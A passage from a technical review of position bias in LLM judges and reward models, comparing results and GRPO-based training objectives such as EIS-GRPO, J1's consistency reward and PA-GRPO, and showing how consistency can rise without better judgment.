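Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested several already trained judges on six sets of response pairs. They ran each set in its original order, with every pair flipped, and with pairs flipped at random. RRM-7B and the two versions of RM-R1-7B learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and then judge the responses against it. The table shows accuracy on two sets that test whether responses follow instructions, and the average difference between the two fixed orders over all six sets.

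| Judge | Training | PPE-IFEval, one order / reversed | InfoBench, one order / reversed | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 29.6% / 75.8% | 62.3% / 74.2% | 22.0 points |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 54.8% / 50.4% | 81.8% / 69.9% | 4.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | Reinforcement learning | 52.8% / 54.7% | 78.3% / 68.4% | 5.7 |
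| Rubric-RM | Supervised | 70.8% / 67.2% | 80.9% / 78.5% | 2.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | Supervised, then GRPO | 71.8% / 71.0% | 86.1% / 87.9% | 1.2 |

RRM-7B was right in one order but not the other on at least 46.2% of the PPE-IFEval pairs, so its consistency was at most 53.8%. It was right in both orders on at most 29.6% of pairs. With randomly flipped pairs it scored 51.0%, which by itself would suggest that it was guessing. On IFBench, another instruction-following set, flipping the order moved its accuracy from 30.2% to 74.2%.

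The RM-R1 judges have a much weaker overall preference for one position, but that doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. The Qwen2.5 version scored 53.8% and 54.1% on IFBench in the two orders. RRM-7B's scores on the same set differed greatly between orders, which implies that the better response is usually in the same position within each order. RM-R1's near-equal scores therefore suggest that it had little net preference for either position. But at 54% accuracy, up to 92% of its verdicts could still reverse when the responses are swapped, if changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancelled out.

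Differences of a few points may also be noise. When pairs are flipped at random, a judge should score about halfway between its results in the two fixed orders. On FollowBench, another of the six sets, the DeepSeek-based RM-R1 scored 79.0% and 70.6% in the fixed orders, so it should have scored about 75% with random flips, but it scored 69.7%. The gap between Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM is smaller than this discrepancy, though it is an average over six sets and so should be less noisy.

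Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses while training Rubric-ARM's judge and credit this with greatly reducing position bias. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because Rubric-RM was already fairly stable without reinforcement learning and rubrics may themselves help. Rubric-ARM writes its rubric from the request alone, before it sees either response, so the order can't influence the criteria. Training the same judge with and without shuffling would test the effect directly.

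### Comparing the order of the training pairs

| Judge | Order of the training pairs | Evidence during training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero's judge | Balanced, with both orders of each pair in the supervised stage | First-choice rate during GRPO |
| FARE-8B | Not established | Consistency during supervised training |
| EvoGuard | Each pair once, in random order | Accuracy throughout, consistency only before and after |
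| Rubric-ARM | Shuffled during the judge's GRPO training | None for position bias |
| RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B | Not established | None for position bias |

Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report how RRM-7B's training data were arranged, so we can't tell whether the model stayed biased because the data were unbalanced. It could have stayed biased even with balanced data, since GRPO can fail to remove a fixed preference for one position.

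The test of the finished RRM-7B also can't show whether reinforcement learning increased or reduced the bias. The PPE-IFEval results imply that roughly 73% or more of its verdicts favored one position, but Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report a matching figure for the starting model. Even that figure would show only the net change, and could miss a bias that rose and then fell during training, as in Kirin's network. Saved accuracy scores can sometimes narrow the range of possible bias, as they do for EvoGuard at step 100, but they barely narrow it for a judge that is right only about half the time.

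## Whether training for longer reasoning brings position bias with it

Much reinforcement learning now aims to make models reason at length before they answer, typically by training them on math problems with free-form answers. These problems have no options to choose between, so position bias doesn't affect the reward, and any change in it must be a side effect of updates made for other reasons. The evidence on whether this happens comes from models that have already been trained. It looks contradictory at first, because one study links longer reasoning to more position bias and another finds almost none in reasoning models.

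### Bias in the longest answers

A 2026 study of reasoning length found that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had a position bias score of 0.019 over all its answers but 0.071 over the longest quarter. The researchers also cut reasoning off partway and had the model continue from there. In R1-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, shifts towards the preferred position rose from 16% to 32% as the cut came later. These figures come from a news summary of the study, so they deserve less weight than the other measurements in this section.

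The meaning of the rise from 0.019 to 0.071 depends on how the score is calculated. If it is an average over questions, the three quarters with shorter answers must average only about 0.002, so nearly all the bias is in the longest answers. If it measures how unevenly the model spreads its choices, chance alone makes a smaller sample look more uneven. For a standard deviation, this noise doubles when the sample shrinks to a quarter, so the longest quarter should score only about 0.038 even if the whole 0.019 were noise. For a squared measure such as a variance, the noise quadruples, and under the same assumption it would reach 0.076, which could explain the entire rise. Shuffling the length labels among the answers and recomputing the score would show how much of the rise is noise.

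The truncation test comes closer to showing cause and effect, but it could have a selection problem. If the cuts fall at fixed token counts, only long answers reach the late cuts, and those tend to come from hard questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by cutting every answer at the same percentages of its length, then feeding each partial text back to the model and reading the probabilities of the answer choices. Using this protocol to measure position bias would require the model to write separate reasoning for each order of the options, because "so it must be B" refers to a different answer after a shuffle.

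R1-Qwen-7B also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its small R1 models by supervised training on reasoning that the large model had written. A bias in one of them could come from its original weights, from the copied reasoning or from the supervised training itself.

### Thinking mode in five languages

The second finding is from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, whose MMLU test used about 14,000 questions in English and 1,425 in each of four other languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for the correct answer, with the models' thinking modes off. "Step by step" means the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

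| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Average of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

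In English, asking for reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2 unchanged and widened it for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap could still be large in other languages. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic but 2.6 in Chinese.

The claim that thinking models are "nearly immune" is based on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and is supported mainly by V3.2, which had a smaller gap with its thinking mode on. V4 was already close to uniform without thinking, so it had little room to improve, and its accuracy was lower in thinking mode. The comparison also switches thinking on and off only after training has finished. It shows that reasoning before answering can reduce position bias, but not how reinforcement learning affected the bias while the model was learning to reason.

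In another of the paper's tests, only one of 20 documents contained the answer, and the thinking modes again gave more even results across positions. The researchers examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking on. In 38% of these, the non-thinking mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had missed the most relevant one. Thinking seems to reduce position bias at least partly by making the model better at the task. If so, some bias could remain on questions that the model still can't solve after long reasoning.

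### How both findings could be true

The two findings come from different comparisons, one between long and short answers from the same model and the other between a model with and without extended reasoning. In this invented example, a quarter of the questions are hard and get the longest answers. The same positions are best and worst in both groups, so the gaps can be averaged.

| | Easy questions (75%) | Hard questions (25%) | Overall gap |
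|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 4 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| Thinking on | 0 points | 8 points | 2 points |

Thinking reduces the bias on both kinds of question, but the longest answers are still the most biased. An overall gap of 2 points would look like almost no bias, especially since random error alone can produce a gap that large. With 1,425 questions per position and 85% accuracy, an unbiased model would show an average gap of about 1.9 points between its best and worst positions if the four accuracies were independent. The chance gap should be somewhat smaller here because the same questions appear at every position.

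High accuracy can hide the same remaining position bias, as Tamba's ceiling effect suggests, and so can preferences for different positions on different topics. Neither possibility shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 or V4 has such a bias. The published gaps aren't split by difficulty or reasoning length, so the multi-language results can't confirm or rule out a bias confined to long answers.

Such a split would be easy to make, provided that each question stays in the same group however its answer options are ordered. Otherwise, a question that gets short reasoning when the correct answer is at A and long reasoning when it is at D would fall into two groups. Averaging the question's reasoning length over all four orders avoids this. Sorting questions by another model's error rate would be better still, because that measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the tested model's reasoning.

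### Length can be a result of bias

Even a reliable correlation between reasoning length and position bias wouldn't show that longer reasoning causes the bias, because the order of the options may itself change the length. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from models that compared an original machine learning research design with a tampered copy. On items that they answered correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original came second. A test that recorded only the models' choices would have missed this effect.

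A conflict between a first guess and later reasoning may also lengthen an answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compares models' immediate answers with the answers they reach after reasoning. On CharCount, a set of counting questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was right 55.8% of the time when it answered directly and 99.2% after reasoning. It used 32% more tokens on the half of cases where the two answers differed more. If a model's first guess is biased by position, the questions where that guess is wrong may get the longest reasoning. Some of that bias may remain in the final answer, which would make long answers look biased even though reasoning had reduced the bias.

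A correlation can also wrongly suggest that longer reasoning reduces bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies numerical estimates that lean towards a model's own values. For most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, but models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that went against their values. *Value Leakage* therefore concludes that the correlation isn't evidence that longer reasoning helps. Changing the reasoning-effort setting avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the model, decides when to ask for more reasoning.

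*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses this kind of design to study cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. The researchers gave the same 30 items to reasoning models at several reasoning budgets and to a non-reasoning model from each family. No reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. The pooled difference was +0.031 on their bias scale, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so the experiment found no reliable difference. The biases tested did not involve option order, but the same design would work for position bias.

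The effect of reasoning on position bias may also depend on whether the question has a right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asks models to choose between economic options based on which they prefer, and estimates position bias with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first.

| Model | Estimated position bias, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
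| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

If these estimates are shifts in log-odds, as is common in models of choice, Llama would choose between two equally attractive options by picking the one in its favored position 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. Qwen3 8B's bias changed direction and grew with reasoning, although step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced its gap on MMLU. A likely explanation is that reasoning about an exam question can uncover a fact that settles it, while reasoning about a preference can justify whichever option the model already leans towards. Reasoning also generally made choices more deterministic, which can turn a slight bias into a strong one. These results come from prompting finished models, so training for longer reasoning could have a different effect.

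### Routes through rewards and data

Ordinary training can still contain an unintended positional signal. When a program checks answers against a correct answer key, the reward itself has no position bias, but many models are also trained with rewards from a reward model.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found position bias in all of them. They moved the correct answer across positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and, in a second test, placed it first or last among options written as running text. Results varied by 2% to 28% across positions. An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favored the last option, and each of the newer models favored at least one position.

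A small preference of this kind can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose the model being trained writes eight answers that the reward model would otherwise score equally, but the two that choose option D get a bonus of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus, so all eight get the same advantages as if those two had been correct and the others wrong. In a real group, differences in wording and quality also spread the scores, so the bonus would account for only part of the advantage. The bonus could matter only on prompts that list options, and it would be more likely to produce a general habit if it consistently favored the same position across prompts.

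Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether models pick up these biases during training, but their correction method would help to test this. They find a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates two contrasting sets of examples, then subtract each activation's component along that direction. For position, this significantly reduced the variation in three of the reward models, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Training one copy of a model with the original reward model and another with the corrected version would show whether the bias passes from the reward model to the trained model.

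Position bias can also enter through training questions that models write. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models place the correct answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Reasoning variants such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking placed it slightly more evenly than their counterparts, but still substantially unevenly. A developer who trained on such questions without shuffling the options would have a weaker version of the always-A dataset, even if every answer were marked correctly.

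### What a series of checkpoints would have to hold fixed

A difference in position bias between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart could come from differences in their training data, the number of updates or the way they end an answer. Even if reinforcement learning caused it, comparing the finished models would not show whether it appeared early or late in training.

Comparing public versions of a model from several training stages helps narrow down when a bias emerges. Olmo 3 7B is available after pretraining, supervised training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared these four versions on 4,442 open-ended prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and counted a prompt as biased if more than 65% of 30 samples gave the same answer. The share of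 biased prompts rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% after the later stages. None of the prompts lists options, so these figures don't measure position bias. They do show that the model's answers became more repetitive at each stage, which could raise consistency by itself.

Testing the Olmo versions in every option order would show at which training stage position bias changed, but finding when it changed during reinforcement learning requires checkpoints from that stage. Each checkpoint should get the same questions in the same orders, with the same prompt and sampling temperature. The prompt alone can have a large effect. In the multi-language study, adding five example questions with direct answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

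Reasoning length is the hardest variable to hold fixed, because training often increases it. If the test allows 4,000 tokens and later checkpoints often need 6,000, many of their answers will be cut off, and the scoring program may count them as wrong or force a guess. Testing each checkpoint with no reasoning, with a fixed budget and with as much reasoning as it chooses would help separate a change in the underlying position preference from a change in how much the model reasons. Repeating identical prompts, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* does five times per question, would show how often each checkpoint repeats the same answer. A second training run from the same starting weights, with a limit on reasoning length, would test whether learning to reason for longer causes the bias.

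The truncation protocol in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* also allows one model to continue from another's reasoning. A later checkpoint could be given an early checkpoint's partial reasoning and asked to choose an answer, and vice versa. If the two checkpoints favor different positions when given the same reasoning, training has changed how the model turns reasoning into a choice. If the preference instead depends on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning, regardless of which one chooses the answer, training has changed the reasoning itself.

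## Training objectives that reward the same choice in every order

Shuffling the options stops a positional habit from earning extra reward, but ordinary GRPO still treats each order as a separate question and never compares the model's choices across orders. Several research groups have changed the advantage or the reward to add this comparison.

### Pooling the two orders

Suppose a judge picks the first response with probability 0.95, whichever response that is. GRPO samples eight verdicts for each order and calculates advantages within each order. In about 66% of these groups (0.95⁸), all eight verdicts pick the first response, so all the advantages are zero.

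If all 16 verdicts are in one group and all pick the first response, the eight where the better response comes first are right and the other eight are wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 when the better response comes first and −1 when it comes second. The update makes "first" more likely in one order and less likely in the other. A general preference for the first position acts the same way in both orders, so the two effects on it roughly cancel, and the rest of the update favors reading the responses.

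The update is still small, because reinforcing a choice that already has probability p moves its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 for an even choice, 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Pooling doesn't make the average update larger either. In the same units, a separate group moves the log-odds of the correct verdict by nothing about two-thirds of the time and by about 0.35 otherwise, for an average of 0.12. The pooled group averages about 0.09 in each order. When a rare correct verdict turns up on the order that the judge usually gets wrong, a separate group gives it an advantage of +2.65, but the pooled group gives it only about +0.9. Pooling therefore replaces an occasional large update with a small one nearly every time. (These averages treat the verdict as a single choice, with no written reasoning before it.)

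Pooling samples from both orders could still have helped Jia and colleagues, who discarded prompts that the judge got right in every sample or wrong in every sample. When position decides the verdict, the pooled group contains both right and wrong verdicts, so the pair stays in training. A pair that the judge always gets right in both orders is still discarded. The share of pairs that only pooling keeps would also show how often position decided the verdict.

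### EIS-GRPO

The judge in *J4R* learned from both kinds of comparison. The method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways as the same starting point. For a pairwise judge, these are the two orders of the responses. Each verdict's advantage is a sum:

advantage = (reward − mean over both orders)/(standard deviation over both orders) + (reward − mean in this order)/(standard deviation in this order)

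The objective includes the second term because pooling alone can reinforce the wrong answers. The paper gives an example with 16 answers in each order, where the model does well in one order and badly in the other.

| Answers | Separate groups | Pooled only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier order: 12 with reward 1.5 | +0.58 | +1.04 | +1.62 |
| Easier order: 4 with reward 1.0 | −1.73 | +0.28 | −1.45 |
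| Harder order: 4 with reward 1.0 | +1.73 | +0.28 | +2.02 |
| Harder order: 12 with reward 0 | −0.58 | −1.23 | −1.81 |

(For the third row, the paper prints +1.73 under pooling, but its formula gives +0.28, which is also the value that its sum uses.)

Pooling alone gives the four worst answers in the easier order a positive advantage, at least as large as that of the four best answers in the harder order. It also shrinks the gap in advantage between good and bad answers in the easier order from 2.31 to 0.76, so training does less to improve the model's answers in that order.

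To train the judge, the researchers built about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to math and reading-comprehension problems. They started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and sampled 16 verdicts per order. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, the right format added 0.5, and the wrong format subtracted 0.5. They compared EIS-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on balanced data, where each pair appears once, and on duplicated data, where each pair appears in both orders as two unrelated prompts. The table shows results on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, assuming the judge always names a winner.

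| Training | Relative time | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Order-averaged accuracy | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.9% | 49.1% | 64.7% | 19.7% |
| GRPO, balanced | 1 | 73.4% | 52.0% | 65.3% | 21.4% |
| GRPO, duplicated, 16 verdicts per prompt | 1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 63.1% | 24.9% |
| GRPO, duplicated, 32 verdicts per prompt | 2 | 77.7% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 26.0% |
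| Pooled advantage only | 1 | 69.4% | 49.1% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 81.1% | 56.9% | 66.3% | 24.3% |

EIS-GRPO had the highest consistency and took no longer than GRPO on balanced data. Results were similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the researchers built, where consistency rose from 68.6% to 80.5%. Consistency and consistent accuracy improved fairly steadily during training.

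Training with the pooled advantage alone barely changed the judge. The small average update probably doesn't fully explain this, because the 95% example suggests an update only somewhat weaker than ordinary GRPO's.

EIS-GRPO's advantage also depended on sampling enough verdicts per pair. With 16 verdicts instead of 32, its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9%, slightly below the 75.5% that ordinary GRPO reached with 32 on balanced data. It was 72.5% with 24 verdicts and 80.0% with 64, so the benefit appeared between 24 and 32 and then levelled off. If each figure comes from a single run, some of the jump may be chance.

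Training on the new data lowered accuracy on HHH, a test of judging helpful and harmless replies, from 83.3% to 77.8%. Accuracy also fell slightly on long-form answers and rose slightly on summaries. A judge that started from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all three, so the losses may come from specializing a model that was already a good judge of chat.

### Rewarding a verdict only if it survives the swap

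*J1* changes the reward itself rather than how GRPO compares rewards. Its verdict-consistency reward is 1 if the judge picks the better response in both orders and 0 otherwise. Both orders of a pair go into the same training batch so that a program can check them together.

Under this objective, a correct verdict earns a reward only if the verdict in the opposite order is also correct. Training therefore pushes the judge towards the correct verdict in one order in proportion to its probability of being correct in the other. For the judge that picks the first response 95% of the time, the push is at 95% of full strength when the better response comes second and only 5% when it comes first, so training concentrates on the order the judge usually gets wrong.

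The same dependence weakens training on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong in both orders. If it is right only 10% of the time in each order, the push towards the correct verdict is a tenth of what an ordinary correctness reward would give, before GRPO rescales the advantages. An ordinary reward averages 0.5 for a judge that is right in only one order, but this reward is 0, the same as for a judge that is wrong in both, so it does not discourage a change from one correct verdict to none.

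The training set had 22,000 pairs, of which 17,000 came from real user requests and 5,000 from math problems. A model produced the worse response to a user request by writing an altered version of the request and answering that instead. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed on the roughly 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness before and after different kinds of training. The shares are calculated from the reported accuracies, and unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

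| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| GRPO, one random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| GRPO, both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| Verdict-consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |

Showing the judge both orders of every pair barely changed its consistency. Its verdict flipped on 36.8% of pairs, compared with 36.7% when it saw one random order. The consistency reward reduced the flip rate to 28.7%.

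The judge flipped less often, but its judgment didn't improve. Compared with training on both orders, the share of pairs it got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share right in both rose by 4.8 points and the share right in neither rose by 5.8. A reward with no half credit would be expected to produce this pattern, but a single comparison can't establish that it was the cause.

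On JudgeBench, the consistency reward raised consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4% and order-averaged accuracy from 57.3% to 58.5%, so the reward doesn't always lower accuracy. But the main J1 models were trained on data in both orders without this reward, as their reported scores show, so their success isn't evidence for it.

### PA-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues' PA-GRPO combines a pooled advantage with a reward for giving the same answer in every order. To compute the advantage, it pools all the answers to a question across its different orders and subtracts one shared mean from their rewards. Unlike EIS-GRPO, it has no second term for each order. The earlier tests measured PA-GRPO's remaining label and position biases separately.

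For a pairwise judge, a right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The program then matches each verdict in one order with a verdict in the other. Both get a further +1 if they choose the same response and −1 if they don't. Small adjustments for length and format complete the reward. Leaving those out, a verdict earns:

| Verdict in this order | Verdict in the other order is right | Verdict in the other order is wrong |
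|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

When the verdict in the other order is wrong, a correct verdict earns no more than a wrong one, because the accuracy bonus and the disagreement penalty cancel. The incentive to be right therefore depends on the verdict in the other order, as it does with J1's reward. Averaged over the pair, two wrong verdicts earn 0, while one right and one wrong earn −1.

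The balance between accuracy and consistency depends on the weight given to agreement. When the judge is wrong in one order, at half weight a right verdict in the other order receives +0.5 and a wrong verdict receives −0.5, so the reward still favors accuracy. At double weight, the right verdict receives −1 and the wrong one +1, so the reward favors repeating the mistake. Zheng and colleagues tested three weights, from half to double, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the weight increased, accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%, while consistency rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%. The changes are small but in the direction the reward implies.

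For multiple-choice questions, an answer gets the agreement bonus if it matches the most common choice across all orders. When the most common choice is wrong, a correct minority answer and the wrong majority answer both earn 0, and any other wrong answer earns −2. If two choices tie for most common, every answer gets the disagreement penalty.

The next table separates the two components for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the trained versions saw the options in several orders, but only the last three used a training objective that linked those orders. Results after training are averages over three runs.

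| Training | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench consistent accuracy | RewardBench consistency | RewardBench consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 22.2% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| GRPO with agreement reward | 83.1% | 66.5% | 79.0% | 61.9% |
| GRPO with pooled advantage | 84.2% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| PA-GRPO, with both | 88.0% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 62.3% |

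Ordinary GRPO accounts for 55 of the 63 points gained in MT-Bench consistency, so most of the improvement didn't require a new objective. The two components together then added more than the sum of their separate effects.

The pooled advantage alone raised consistency here, whereas in *J4R* it had no effect. One possible reason is how Zheng and colleagues chose their training data. They ran Llama on each candidate question or pair in different orders and kept only those where its choice changed. Separate groups are most likely to contain identical rewards in these cases, which is where pooling helps most. CompassJudger was also far more consistent than Llama before training, so fewer of its pairs would have had this problem.

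The selection removes pairs that Llama got wrong in both orders, so training never corrects those mistakes directly. Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models, which could have been consistent on some of the selected pairs and inconsistent on some of the rejected ones.

### Correcting the average preference of a batch

Jia and colleagues tried a lighter correction that doesn't compare the two orders of a pair. They count how many verdicts in a training batch go to the first response and how many go to the second, then multiply the advantage of each correct verdict by

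(number of verdicts for the other position) / (half the batch size)

If 60 of 100 verdicts favor the first response, the method multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict for the first response by 40/50, or 0.8, and that of a correct verdict for the second by 1.2. This was meant to reduce the variation in the first-choice rate from batch to batch, since GRPO was already bringing the average to about 50%.

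Reweighting needs no extra samples, but it can't produce a learning signal from a group whose advantages are all zero. It also does little if the judge favors the first response on stories and the second on poems, because the two biases may cancel out across the batch. Every weight would then be close to 1, even if the judge ignored quality completely.

The weighting applies only to correct verdicts, so wrong ones keep their full penalty. For the 95% judge, in a batch where 95 of 100 verdicts go to the first response, a correct second-position verdict has a weight of 1.9. This raises the advantage of a lone correct verdict among eight from +2.65 to about +5.0. When the better response comes first, the weight on correct verdicts drops to 0.1, but a lone mistaken vote for the second response still gets −2.65. Because that penalty supplies most of the push towards the first response, the weighting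 weakens this push much less than it strengthens the correction when the better response comes second.

### Agreement without an answer key

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a judge without human labels. Its "consistency" is agreement between repeated verdicts on the same prompt, not between verdicts on different orders of the responses. The judge writes several verdicts on a prompt, each counting as −1 if it favors the first response or +1 if it favors the second. The program adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels it assigned to the prompt in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. Verdicts that match the label earn +1 and the others earn −1, but all earn 0 if the total is zero. A matching verdict earns another 0.1 if its written critique is among those most similar to the rest, and an unreadable answer gets −5.

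This reward does not itself prevent position bias. If the 95% judge sees the better response second, it still casts nearly all its votes for the first response, so the program labels the first response as better. Any verdict for the better response then loses reward, and the bias grows. Earlier labels with the same error make the new label harder to overturn.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless report that the method reduces position bias. Their results on JudgeBench, which counts a judge as correct only if it is right in both orders, are compatible with that. Qwen3-4B's consistent accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% after ordinary GRPO with true labels. Qwen3-8B's rose from 54.3% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary GRPO. The smaller model judged about 17 more pairs correctly than it did after ordinary GRPO, and the larger one about five more.

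These models may have started with a position bias mild enough for content to decide most votes. Reinforcing the majority verdict would then make correct verdicts more reliable in both orders. On pairs where position decides the majority, the same training should make the judge less consistent. Testing on pairs grouped by how often the starting model reversed its verdict would show whether training has both effects.

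### Making position useless as a clue

A developer can also keep GRPO as it is and change the data so that position doesn't predict which answer will earn reward. Balancing how often the rewarded answer appears in each position achieves this on average, and including every pair in both orders achieves it exactly.

The benefit of ordinary GRPO depends on the starting bias. For Llama on MT-Bench, GRPO with varied orders produced about 88% of PA-GRPO's total gain in consistency. For CompassJudger on JudgeBench, GRPO on balanced data produced 4.6 points of EIS-GRPO's 12.3-point gain, or about 37%. Llama initially reversed its verdict on about three-quarters of the MT-Bench pairs, while CompassJudger did so on less than a third of the JudgeBench pairs. The experiments differ in many other ways, but ordinary training may correct a strong, general preference more easily than the inconsistency that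 remains on difficult pairs. *J4R* finds that 11 judges, including some trained with reinforcement learning, are much less consistent on hard reasoning tasks than on simpler ones.

Balancing is less reliable in supervised training. *J4R* used Llama-3.1-70B to write judgments for the same pairs, balanced the correct labels between the two positions, and trained CompassJudger to imitate the correct judgments. CompassJudger's consistency fell from 68.9% to 62.9% on JudgeBench and from 68.6% to 57.1% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Training it to prefer correct judgments over incorrect ones left consistency almost unchanged. The paper suggests that imitating text unlike its own hurt the judge and that the teacher's ability limited what it could learn. Balanced labels can remove the reward for following position, but the judge may still not learn a better way to choose.

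### Consistency can rise without better judgment

The identity for swapped pairs shows what a gain in consistency is worth. Rearranging it gives

change in consistent accuracy = change in order-averaged accuracy + half the change in consistency

If a judge becomes more consistent while its order-averaged accuracy stays the same, its consistent accuracy rises by half a point for every point of consistency gained. Of the pairs whose verdicts no longer reverse, half are now judged correctly in both orders and half incorrectly in both. Papers on judges often report consistent accuracy as their main result, so this gain can look like better judgment.

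EIS-GRPO made the judge much more consistent across orders and perhaps slightly more accurate. Consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 7.7 points. Of these, 6.1 came from greater consistency and only 1.6 from higher order-averaged accuracy, or about six of the 350 pairs. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from 19.7% to 24.3%. On ReasoningJudgeBench, order-averaged accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%.

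When GRPO was run on duplicated data with 32 verdicts per prompt, consistency on JudgeBench rose by 8.9 points, but order-averaged accuracy fell by about 1.9. Consistent accuracy rose by 2.6 points, so looking only at that figure would hide the loss. On ReasoningJudgeBench, order-averaged accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

PA-GRPO usually avoided the trade-off. Across three models and seven benchmarks, it was more consistent than ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons and more accurate in 19. Accuracy fell in the other two, from 86.8% to 84.4% for Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and from 61.4% to 59.4% for Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench. In the JudgeBench comparison, consistency rose by one point but consistent accuracy fell from 45.1% to 43.4%, so more of the judge's stable verdicts were wrong.

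Even when accuracy doesn't fall, a model can become more consistent mostly by making the same wrong choice in both orders. On RewardBench, Llama was 5.8 points more consistent when trained with PA-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO. Only 0.8 points of this came from pairs it got right in both orders. The other five points came from pairs it got wrong in both, which made up 20.4% of pairs with PA-GRPO and 15.4% with GRPO.

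A judge can make the same choice in every order for a bad reason. For example, if it always picks the longer response, swapping the responses will not change its choice, so testing both orders cannot reveal the problem. Detecting it requires pairs with known answers, including some where the better response is shorter.

Stable mistakes also matter when the judge supplies the reward for another model. If the judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order and the training program counts that as a tie, the model has no preference to learn from the pair. After consistency training, the judge may prefer the worse response in both orders. If the judge's accuracy hasn't improved, the program gets more usable comparisons, but only half of the additional ones are right.

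### Computing costs, and judging one response at a time

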